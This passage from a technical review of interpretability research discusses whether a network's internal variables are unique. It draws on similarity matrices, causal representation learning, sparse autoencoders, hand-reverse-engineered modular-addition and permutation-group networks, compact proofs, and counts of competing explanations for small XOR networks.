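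Theiss and colleagues demonstrate this with small networks trained on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Training networks with two hidden neurons produced two families of solutions, and the similarity matrices of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. The researchers copied a neuron from one family into a network of the other, gave it zero outgoing weights, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. The network's function did not change, but its similarity matrix became more like that of the family the neuron came from.

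Wider networks have more of this freedom. Suppose a researcher compares a ReLU network with some reference, such as brain recordings, on P inputs, and no input is redundant in a certain linear sense (typical if the inputs are images and P is small). If the network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than it needs to compute its function (44 more for ten images), the correlation between its similarity matrix and the reference can be arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

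### Choosing the smallest weights

The rescaled copying network is wasteful. The squares of its weights add up to 200.02, compared with 4 for the identity network. If the first layer multiplies x₁ by α and x₂ by β, and the second layer undoes this, the total is

α² + 1/α² + β² + 1/β²,

and for positive α and β it is smallest when both equal 1. Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this: all optimal two-layer linear networks with the smallest total squared weights have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data.

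For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest weights removes idle neurons, because these add to the size of the weights without contributing to the output. Each remaining feature then affects the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the output. The matrix is unique if the neurons that produce the function's bends can also produce its linear part without extra neurons, and if the matrices formed from these neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are linearly independent. All the XOR solutions meet both conditions, at any width. But the result covers only symmetries within one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of symmetries accounts for the whole fiber of a function.

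Training may or may not favour small weights. Braun and colleagues calculated which linear networks tolerate random noise best. Noise in the second layer's weights does more harm when the activations are large, and noise in the first layer's weights does more harm when the second layer's weights are large. The networks most robust to noise in their weights therefore have small activations and small second-layer weights, and their similarity matrix is unique. Neither robustness to input noise nor accuracy on new data has this effect. They describe the preference for small weights as an inductive bias, not a general principle.

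A unique similarity matrix also doesn't uniquely determine the neurons. In the copying network, W₁ could be any rotation and W₂ its inverse, without changing the inner products or the total of 4. For example, the two neurons could carry scaled versions of the inputs' sum and difference. A ReLU network allows fewer such changes, because rotating the activations before a ReLU generally changes the result.

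An idle neuron can mislead someone who compares activations, but it can be identified from the weights because its outgoing weights are zero. The weights still don't show which of two equally simple sets of axes to treat as the variables.

### What equal outputs guarantee

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a theorem that at first seems to conflict with the elephants. It implies that if two language models give the same score to every possible next word on every input, multiplying one model's final hidden layer by an invertible matrix and adding a constant shift (an affine map) gives the other's.

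Leaving out biases, let h(x) and h*(x) be the two models' final hidden vectors, and let Λ and Λ* be the matrices that turn them into scores. The theorem assumes that both vectors have the same dimension d, that the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions, and that both matrices have rank d. Equal scores mean that

Λ*h*(x) = Λh(x) for every x.

Since Λ* has rank d, one can undo the multiplication by it, which leaves h*(x) = Bh(x) with the same matrix B for every input. The other assumptions make B invertible, and biases add the constant shift.

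The digit classifier does not meet these conditions. It has 1,024 hidden neurons but only ten outputs, so its final matrix has rank at most ten. Adding an idle neuron also violates them, because it puts a column of zeros into the matrix. Language models usually have many more words in their vocabulary than dimensions in their final layer, so the conditions are much more plausible for them.

An affine map can still change distances and angles and mix the axes. The two copying networks, for example, satisfy the theorem with a B that multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1. The map does preserve the properties that a linear probe can detect. (A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict a property.) If a probe can detect sentiment in one model, an adjusted probe can detect it in the other. The theorem also applies only to the final layer. It can show that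 two models contain the same linearly readable information about sentiment, which is weaker than showing that sentiment is a separate variable in either of them.

### Recovering the variables behind the data

Causal representation learning looks for axes that correspond to the hidden variables in the process that produced the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that observations alone are not enough to find these axes, even if the hidden variables are statistically independent.

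For example, suppose that two independent variables z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution, determine an image x = g(z₁, z₂). Define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal. A function that converts u and v back into z₁ and z₂ and then applies g describes the same images. Both descriptions give every image the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But their variables differ, since changing z₁ alone changes both u and v. The same trick works for other continuous distributions if one reshapes each variable to be normal, rotates, and then reshapes back.

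Knowing all of a network's weights doesn't remove this ambiguity. The weights of an image generator show which internal coordinates it uses, but a generator built on u and v could produce the same images as one built on z₁ and z₂.

The theorem shows that no method works for every possible data-generating process. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real processes may still have structure that leads some models to the right variables. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, and Joshi and colleagues cite their work for the claim that reconstruction error does not show which model has found the right variables.

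With further assumptions, a researcher can choose between the two sets of variables. For example, the researcher may know that each intervention changes just one variable. If an intervention shifts only the average of z₁ in some of the images, the averages of both u and v shift too, so the researcher can reject u and v. Sparsity can work in a similar way. Sparse shift autoencoders compare pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts, and look for coordinates in which few numbers change within each pair. Other methods use changes over time, or several kinds of measurement of the same object.

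### A theorem with its assumptions

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) makes assumptions about how the hidden factors act on the data, rather than about the factors' distribution. Its easiest theorem to state concerns factors that affect separate parts of each observation, such as objects that each control their own pixels.

Let g be the true process that turns K factors into an observation, and let ĝ be a learned model that does the same with its own K factors. The theorem assumes that:

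- g and ĝ are smooth and have smooth inverses near every point.
- ĝ can produce every observation that g can.
- Each factor, true or learned, can vary a little in any direction from any starting point, whatever the others are doing.
- At any given setting of the true factors, no coordinate of the observation responds to more than one of them.
- No true factor splits into smaller parts that affect separate coordinates. (A factor that is a single number always passes.)
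- At any given setting of the learned factors, no coordinate responds to more than one of them either.

Around every point, each learned factor then matches exactly one true factor, up to order and an invertible change of scale. A second theorem extends the match from small regions to the whole space, if that space does not have certain kinds of holes or gaps.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightnesses s₁ and s₂. A rival model with factors u = s₁ + s₂ and v = s₁ − s₂ must set the first pixel to (u + v)/2. That pixel then depends on both factors, which violates the last assumption. More generally, if one true factor were spread over two learned factors, those two would control separate coordinates. The true factor would then have separable parts, which the theorem rules out.

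The theorem holds even if the factors are correlated, as many things in the world are. But it makes the strong assumption that the true factors act on separate coordinates, which fails if even one shadow falls across two objects. Matthes and colleagues have other versions that allow some overlap but require further conditions. Someone who has the learned model's weights could check whether the model's own factors act on separate coordinates, but could not confirm from the weights that the true factors do.

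### A check on a real optical system

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a "light tunnel", a chamber with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, a camera and several sensors. The experimenters controlled the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The task was to recover these five numbers from the camera images and sensor readings. The images contained enough information to do this, since an ordinary network trained with the correct values could read all five from them.

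One method that relies on interventions assumes that the hidden variables influence one another linearly with Gaussian noise, that they determine the image exactly, and that each variable has a set of images in which someone has intervened on it alone. Gamella and colleagues chose the lamp and filter settings to fit these assumptions and collected 10,000 images under each of six conditions. The average correlation between the recovered and true variables was 0.285, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.891 when they replaced the real images with ones from a noise-free simulator. They conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise from the lamp and camera.

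A method that compares several kinds of measurement recovered the lamp colours from the images and light readings. It failed on the filter angles, even though one of its inputs was an almost direct reading of an angle. The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences of images and labels showing which variable the experimenters changed at each step. The share of variance it explained in the matching true variables (R²) averaged 0.092 on the real data and 0.120 on the simulated data, so camera noise can't be the main reason it failed. Gamella and colleagues searched widely for better settings and consulted some of the methods' developers, but could not say whether the training procedure, the choice of network or the amount of data was the cause.

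The theorem about separate coordinates would not have helped here, because turning a filter dims the same pixels that the lamp lights up. However, this is one physical system, and the experimenters generated the causal relations between the five inputs artificially. They say a failure on such a simple system is more informative than a success would be.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues think interpretability research has a related problem, in that its claims often need stronger evidence than its experiments provide. They sort claims and evidence into the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels, and illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

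| Level | Experiment | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replace the activations and measure how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new attacks |
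| Counterfactual | Take one prompt on which the model complied, and find a change that would have made it refuse | The change would have caused a refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

A correlation between activations and behavior does not show that one causes the other. A layer's activations might predict refusal only because something in an earlier layer affects both. Even experiments that change the activations may not identify a unique set of neurons responsible for refusal, since changing a different set might have the same effect.

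The argument applies to sparse autoencoders, which are among the field's most common tools. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Several different lists can do this about equally well, so finding one that researchers can interpret does not show that it is the only one. Joshi and colleagues add that automatic methods for describing features can score well even on random structure.

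In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the experiments had shown. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and the researchers attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

Some researchers argue that a tool's success on one task supports its use on others only if that success rules out explanations that would fit the first task but fail on the next. This is their answer to the possible objection that a tool only has to work, whether or not it has found the true variables. They cite probes trained on sparse autoencoder features, which can fail when the data change.

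### What full access adds

A researcher who has a neural network's weights can run the same prompt twice and change any activation the second time. Comparing the runs shows exactly what that change does, as long as any random choices stay the same. Few other sciences allow experiments this complete. A doctor who gives a patient a drug, for example, cannot observe how that patient would have done without it.

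Questions about concepts, such as what a model would have written if it had been more honest, are harder because researchers must decide which activations to change, by how much, and what to hold fixed. They can compute the result of each choice from the weights, but the weights do not show which choice counts as "more honest".

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a figure who picks one of six positions at random. Positions 1 to 3 are on the left and 4 to 6 are on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even ones give −1. Someone who records only the side and the reward will notice that the left side gives +1 two thirds of the time, and might propose a causal model in which the side affects the reward. Whether this model correctly predicts the effect of going left depends on which action "go left"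 refers to, and even complete knowledge of the system does not settle that. The model is right if the phrase means picking one of the three left positions at random, but wrong if it means taking the shortest walk to the left side, which ends at position 2 and so always gives −1.

They argue that theorems of the kind used in causal representation learning do not close this gap. Even if a method recovers the hidden variables up to order and scale, the resulting causal model may mispredict the effects of actions absent from the data. They also argue that there is no single correct causal representation, because different sets of variables can support correct predictions about different sets of actions.

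Whether a network looks modular can also depend on the choice of variables. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes recurrent networks that perform several cognitive tasks and show no separate groups of neurons for different computations. Analyzing subspaces, which are sets of directions that can each involve every neuron, revealed strong double dissociations, in which some subspaces supported one computation but not another and other subspaces did the reverse. Grammar and meaning were similarly separable in language models, even though the same neurons took part in both. Someone who ablated only single neurons could have concluded that these computations were inseparable.

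### Testing methods on known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether current methods find directions that each control one concept. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each sentence for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make concepts occur together more often, for example by including more positive sentences about science. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

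The features looked good when judged by correlations. Most were informative about only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from them. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over many features, so a classifier generally needed about ten to reach its best performance.

Mueller and colleagues then intervened on the feature that correlated most strongly with each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment. They set the feature to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed. They defined a feature's selectivity as its effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others. Across three kinds of autoencoder, two levels of correlation between concepts and both models, mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. The combined side effects were therefore typically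 larger than the intended effect, though the intended concept may still have changed more than any other single concept. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

The features did not interfere with one another, however. When the researchers changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Effects can add up this way even when a feature affects more than one concept. If one feature raises sentiment by 3 units and tense by 2, and another raises tense by 4, changing both raises tense by 6, but the first feature still changes both sentiment and tense. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing two features occupy separate subspaces does not establish that they control separate concepts.

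This was a small test, with four concepts, artificial sentences and two fairly small models. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may also push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Choosing features by their correlation with the input may pick the wrong ones. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Linear probes could tell the four concepts apart, so the information was separable in the activations. The low selectivity could mean that the methods missed the right directions, or that these models do not keep the concepts separate when they produce text.

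## Small trained networks reverse-engineered by hand

A network's variables are easiest to find when the network does one job that mathematicians already fully understand. Several groups have therefore trained small networks on arithmetic and reverse-engineered them by hand. They came close to the complete specification that Bereska and Gavves hope for, but they found different algorithms in the same kind of network.

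### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, results wrap round at a fixed number P, as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 when P is 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with P = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the other pairs too, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues concluded that by then the network was adding numbers by rotating points around a circle.

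The method is easier to follow with P = 7, where neighbouring numbers sit 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart. To add 3 and 6:

1. Put each number on the circle. The number 3 sits at 154.3°, which has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43. The number 6 sits at 308.6°, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle with the addition formulas from trigonometry. The cosine is (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the sine is (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97.
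3. Score every possible answer c by how well its own point lines up with this one. With w = 2π/P, the score is cos(w(a + b − c)). The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score less than zero.
4. Repeat with other spacings around the circle, and add up the scores. If neighbouring numbers sit 102.9° apart instead, the answer 2 again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.22. In total, 2 now leads by 2 to 0.40.

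The last step matters more when P is large. On a single circle with 113 points, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network used five spacings, or frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues read the beginning and the end of this algorithm from the weights, and the middle mostly from the activations:

| Step | Where they looked | What they found |
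|---|---|---|
| Numbers to sines and cosines | Weights that turn each number into a vector (the embedding) | Only six frequencies of any size, five of which matter later |
| Multiplication | Activations of the 512 neurons on every pair | A quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 neurons |
| Sines and cosines of the sum | Activations, measured along the directions that the final weights read | The expected functions of a + b explain 93% to 98% of the variance |
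| Scores | Weights from the neurons to the scores | Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, leave out less than 0.55% of the matrix by size |

They then tested the account with ablations. The loss here is the network's average penalty for giving the right answer a low probability.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
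| Keep only the terms in a + b in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without those ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing everything else slightly improves its performance. The trigonometric account therefore describes a cleaned-up version of the network and leaves out some small imperfections in the actual one.

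Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study training. They tracked how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and found that this performance began to improve well before the sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs. The network had been building the general method for thousands of passes before the jump, which came as it got rid of the memorised answers.

### A different way to get the same sums

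Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to a network can change the method it learns. They trained two similar transformers on P = 59. One had normal attention and learned the method above, which they call the Clock. They fixed the other's attention to always give both numbers equal weight. This network also put the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle.

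With P = 7 again, the points for 3 and 6 average to (−0.14, −0.17). Doubling this point's angle gives the angle of the sum. A ReLU layer can do that approximately, because it can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t:

- |−0.14| − |−0.17| ≈ −0.04 approximates the cosine part.
- The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives about 0.20 for the sine part.

The point (−0.04, 0.20) is at about 100°, and the nearest number on the circle is 2, at 102.9°. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza algorithm. Their trained networks used a more complicated version of the doubling step.

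The two algorithms give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In the Clock, the answer 2 scores 1 for both 3 + 6 and 1 + 1. In the Pizza, it still scores 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because the average of two points far apart on the circle is close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in the equal-attention network and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The network needs several circles because each one gives low scores to the correct answers for different pairs. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

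Both networks have circles in their embedding weights, so anyone who looked only at those weights might have assumed that the networks worked the same way. They differ in the middle step, which Nanda and colleagues had inferred by fitting formulas to activations. This difference is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which concern networks that compute the same function. These two networks choose the same answers but give them different scores, so they compute different functions.

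Zhong and colleagues also varied attention strength gradually between the two designs. Networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention got stronger, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 12% or less of those with two, three or four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions for future study. Some of these arrange the numbers along lines or twisted curves.

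### Two readings of one network

The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five items. Combining two of them, written ab, means doing b and then a, and unlike in addition, the order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to compute ab from a and b.

They proposed that these networks use a generalisation of the rotation method. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations. For S₅, they can be 5×5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates, and dropping one redundant dimension gives the four-dimensional "standard" representation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the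 diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). For the 5×5 matrices, the trace is the number of items that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is five for the correct c and at most three for any other.

Chughtai and colleagues found plenty of evidence for this. The standard representation and a simpler one, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd, together explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's scores. The embedding used only 17 of its 120 available dimensions, exactly as many as these two representations need. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, although it made up only about 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons.

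Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons respond to simple facts about each permutation. For example, a neuron may help determine whether ab moves item 1 to place 5. That depends only on where b moves item 1 and from which place a moves an item to place 5. If both are place 3, then ab moves item 1 to place 5.

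A neuron can compare the two places by assigning a number to each possible place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for places 1 to 5, and subtracting the number for b's place from the number for a's. The result is zero exactly when the places match. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. When either neuron is active, it raises the scores of the answers that do *not* move item 1 to place 5. The 25 such combinations of item and place together determine the answer.

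The permutations that move item 1 to a given place form a coset, and networks also used other kinds of cosets. Stander and colleagues checked every neuron in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆ (rearrangements of six items) against every subgroup of the relevant group. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, some choice of cosets helped account for the inputs, usually almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that did not fit did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

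They could not find the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had described, apart from the trivial one-dimensional case. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well. For example, in the coset account, an answer c scores well if it sends many items to the same places as ab does. The number of such items equals the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, so the coset account also predicts the trace pattern, without any matrix multiplication.

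### Interventions that could not confirm the answer

Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the networks and predicting what each change would do if the networks were using cosets. All the results matched. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no smaller subgroups that give useful cosets, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

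| Change | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Both columns show the same pattern, including the oddest result, that the absolute value lowers the loss. Stander and colleagues had cited this result as something the matrix account doesn't predict. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks that work differently also pass them.

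Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly. Every network they examined had both the properties that Chughtai and colleagues reported and those that Stander and colleagues reported. But neither account explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues had not said which numbers a neuron gives to the five places, and a bad choice could ruin the calculation.

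The third account fills this gap. In the standard representation, each of the five places corresponds to a vector, and every permutation simply shuffles the five vectors. The network picks one direction and measures how far each vector extends along it. Call these five numbers heights, h₁ to h₅. They are what each neuron adds and subtracts, and all the neurons in the circuit use the same ones. The formula that Wu and colleagues give for the circuit then simplifies to

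score of c = constant − Σₘ max(0, h(π(m)) − h(m)), where π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

Here π is what remains of the answer c after cancelling a and b. The penalty is half the total vertical distance that π moves the items, so it is 0 when c is right, because π then moves nothing. With three items at heights 1, 0 and −1, the penalty is 1 if π swaps two neighbours and 2 for any other rearrangement.

This also explained why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. In the standard representation, the permutations shuffle a set of five vectors, while the smallest such set in the other representation has ten. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

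### Grading an explanation by the proof it yields

A further test of the three accounts came from compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The goal is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every input always works and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes a lot of computation. A good explanation of how the network works should make a shorter proof possible, so researchers can grade an explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy.

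A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the proof does not assume the explanation is correct. Wherever the explanation is incomplete or inexact, the proof uses the worst case that the network's weights allow, so a bad explanation leads to a low guarantee, possibly 0%.

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks have a single attention head and no feedforward layer. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Across 151 networks with different random starting weights, some of the proofs came out as follows:

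| Proof | What it exploits | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network splits into three paths, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | Also, one or two directions capture most of each path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

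The cubic proof saves so much work because it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. If the network gets all the relevant ones right, a mathematical argument extends this result to the remaining sequences. The shorter proofs rely more on the explanation and lose accuracy because the explanation isn't exact.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the next-highest score. It then works out an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead for a pair of inputs exceeds this limit, the real network is proved to answer that pair correctly. In the third account, the lead depends only on π, so it is the same for every pair, and the program can find it by running the idealised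 network once.

The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The third account averaged 50.4%, because its guarantee was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 for brute force. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as different neurons in a network using different heights. Excluding the networks with known departures like this left 55, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks, and they identified the rest from the failed proofs.

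A low guarantee is weaker evidence than a high one, because it may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the proof makes needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their coset proof, and say that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations in the field, treats compact proofs as a test for any causal account of a network, since they reward accuracy and simplicity. But compact proofs don't show that an explanation is the only good one, because a second explanation might lead to an equally good proof.

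### Why small leftovers matter

Assuming the worst case greatly weakens a proof when a network contains many small unexplained effects. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 contributions to a score, each of size 0.1 and as likely to be positive as negative. They typically add up to about 1 in size, so if the right answer leads by 3, the network will hardly ever make a mistake. But a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for all 100 having the same sign, which gives a total of 10, so it can't guarantee that the network is right.

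Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention head. One matrix, the product of several smaller ones, determines how much attention the head pays to each number. Its strongest direction is about 620 times as strong as the next, so attention depends almost entirely on the number's size. Multiplying the matrices out takes time, so the researchers tried to shorten the proof by replacing each one with its own strongest direction. Each replacement introduced a small error. Because they didn't know how the errors interact, they had to assume that the errors reinforce each other at every multiplication. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

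They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, part of what a network computes may have no description much simpler than the weights themselves, which would be a problem for anyone who wants a complete specification. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical rather than worst-case behaviour.

### Newer work, and the distance to large models

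Researchers are still revising the explanation of modular addition. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Yip, Agrawal and Gross that better explains the ReLU step. Each neuron takes in both numbers with its own shift in angle, and the sum over neurons with many different shifts approximates an integral. The exact integral is proportional to the Pizza formula, including its factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

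*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm underlies the varied solutions that others have found. According to its summary of earlier work, simple one-layer networks learn about P/2 frequencies, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer. If the proposal is right, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, and whether they count as different explanations depends on how much detail one wants. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) finds that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, also rely on a small number of frequencies.

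None of this explains why a network learns one set of frequencies and not another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a "lottery ticket" explanation for two-layer networks. In general, this means that the random starting weights already favour the features the network ends up learning. Chughtai and colleagues had found that S₅ networks similarly learned different representations, and different numbers of them, depending on the starting weights. Reverse-engineering one network therefore shows what kinds of features to expect in the next, but not which ones it has learned.

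Much of this may not carry over to large models. Stander and colleagues list advantages they had that someone studying a language model would not: a small network, a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, and access to every possible input. S₅ has only 14,400 pairs of permutations, while a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs of just four tokens.

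Knowing the mathematics in advance may matter even more. Nanda and colleagues could recognise sines and cosines because trigonometry offers a way to add on a circle. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other operations in modular arithmetic have no such formula to look for, which makes an exact analysis difficult even in a tiny network. Nobody has a formula for most of what language models do, and these models perform many tasks with the same weights. Each of the small networks performed only one task, and Nanda and colleagues say that even their analysis took a great deal of manual work.

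## Counting the explanations that fit the same weights

The researchers who reverse-engineered the S₅ networks had only a few explanations to compare. If a network is small enough, one can list every explanation of a certain kind and count how many pass the field's usual tests. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks with four to ten hidden neurons. Although they knew every weight and could try every combination of inputs, they found many explanations that contradict one another.

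### Circuit error and interchange interventions

An explanation in this study has two parts, an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can start with either part.

Those who start with the place look for a circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network when they remove everything else. They measure its circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the network:

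circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which they agree) / (all inputs).

They then interpret the circuit by labelling each neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The labels have to be consistent, so if an "and" neuron receives one true value and one false value, its activation has to fall in the range that counts as false.

Those who start with the algorithm guess one and search the network for its variables. They test each match with an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another. Take XOR, with inputs A and B. One algorithm for it is

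P = A or B, Q = not both A and B, output = P and Q.

To test whether a certain neuron holds P:

1. Run the network on a "source" input, say A = 0 and B = 1, and record the neuron's activation. P is 1 here.
2. Run the network on a "base" input, say A = 0 and B = 0, but overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. P changes from 0 to 1 and Q is already 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1.
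4. Check whether the network also outputs 1.

Four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. An IIA of 1 means the neuron behaves as P should under every swap.

This is the usual practical test of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

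### All the explanations of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They report the full counts for two of them:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Average interpretations per circuit | 536 | 1,936 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
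| Algorithms with an IIA of 1 somewhere | 2 | 4 |
| Places where those algorithms fit | 159 | 12 |

So neither the algorithm nor its location is unique, whichever one the researcher starts with.

The lists for the second network show where some of the extra explanations come from. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. It contains a first-layer neuron whose activation falls as more of the inputs are 1. A logic gate has only two values, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff, and two cutoffs work:

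| Inputs | Activation | Label with cutoff −0.003 | Label with cutoff 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One of them 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | "Not both" | "Neither" |

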